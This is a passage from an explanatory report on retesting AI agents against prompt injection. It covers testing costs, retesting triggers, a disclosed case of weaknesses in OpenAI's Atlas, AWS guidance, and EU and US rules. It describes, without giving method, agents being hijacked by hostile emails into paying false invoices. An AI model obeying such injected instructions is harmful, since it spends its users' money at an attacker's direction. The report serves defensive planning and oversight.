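If all 12 changes get the quick run, six also get the wider test and two also get expert red teaming, the year's testing costs about $24,200. If this catches both weaknesses before release, the deployer spends less than half of the $54,700 total for quarterly testing.

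The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. If a change that looked harmless gets only the quick run but introduces a weakness, that weakness stays open until a scheduled test finds it. With one full test a year, the delay averages 26 weeks and costs customers $49,400. A second full test each year costs $7,500 and halves that loss. The deployer therefore still needs scheduled full tests as a backstop for changes it misjudged.

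The deployer also has to know when something has changed, because suppliers update models and connector owners add tools without asking it. The harness can compare the model version and tool descriptions with the previous day's and start the quick run if anything differs. Retraining by the developer also counts as a change, even if the new model resists more attacks on average.

The last of the three triggers for retesting is news of an attack, and it is the only one based directly on what attackers have learned. Trying 30 versions of a published attack takes about four hours and costs $550, so doing this 20 times a year costs $11,000. The deployer can cut the cost by skipping attacks that need a tool its agent doesn't have.

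But news of a weakness can arrive late. Zenity told OpenAI about the weaknesses in Atlas in January and presented them publicly in August. The maker of a similar agent who waited for the news would have started testing seven months after OpenAI learned of them. Attackers may never publish the methods they find.

The general recommendation to combine these triggers is based on guidance. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* advises running automated scans at every deployment and on a schedule, with human red teaming at regular intervals based on the agent's risk. It warns against red teaming only at the first launch and against failing to track whether the problems found are fixed. It also recommends that attackers and defenders review the results together, so that each round improves the alarms as well as the agent.

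AWS doesn't say how many weeks or months to leave between tests, and it gives no data on how many weaknesses such a programme finds. The same page recommends an automated testing service that AWS sells. The advice is sensible, but a deployer can't use it to decide between testing every three months and every six. To decide that, the deployer needs its own records of how often repeat tests found new weaknesses and how long those weaknesses had been open.

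### What the rules require, and of whom

Legal and voluntary rules on repeated testing mainly target companies that develop large models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a way to meet this requirement.

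The code's safety and security chapter uses all three kinds of trigger. Signatories do a full risk assessment before releasing a model. They also run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as after a set time or when the model gains new tools or users. They take serious incidents into account too. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

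This chapter deals with very large harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Its security measures mainly protect the model from theft, so a signatory can comply fully even if an assistant built on its model pays false invoices.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits may not include attempts to hijack an agent, because an auditor can instead check whether the developer followed its own procedures.

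Developers' frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. They tie testing mainly to dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, so a new model could obey hostile emails more often than the last one without triggering any requirement. OpenAI has promised to keep hardening Atlas against prompt injection, but the promise sets no testing interval or maximum success rate for attacks.

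The firm that sells the email assistant is not a developer in this sense, so none of these rules requires it to repeat its launch test, though more general law may. If the assistant handles personal data covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the firm must take security measures that suit the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for testing them regularly. The regulation sets no testing schedule and doesn't mention agents. The AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an assistant that pays invoices normally wouldn't be in that group.

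Customers can ask for more in the contract. The owner of a small company could require the deployer to retest the agent before giving it a new tool or raising its payment limit, and to tell her when the latest test was run and on which model version.
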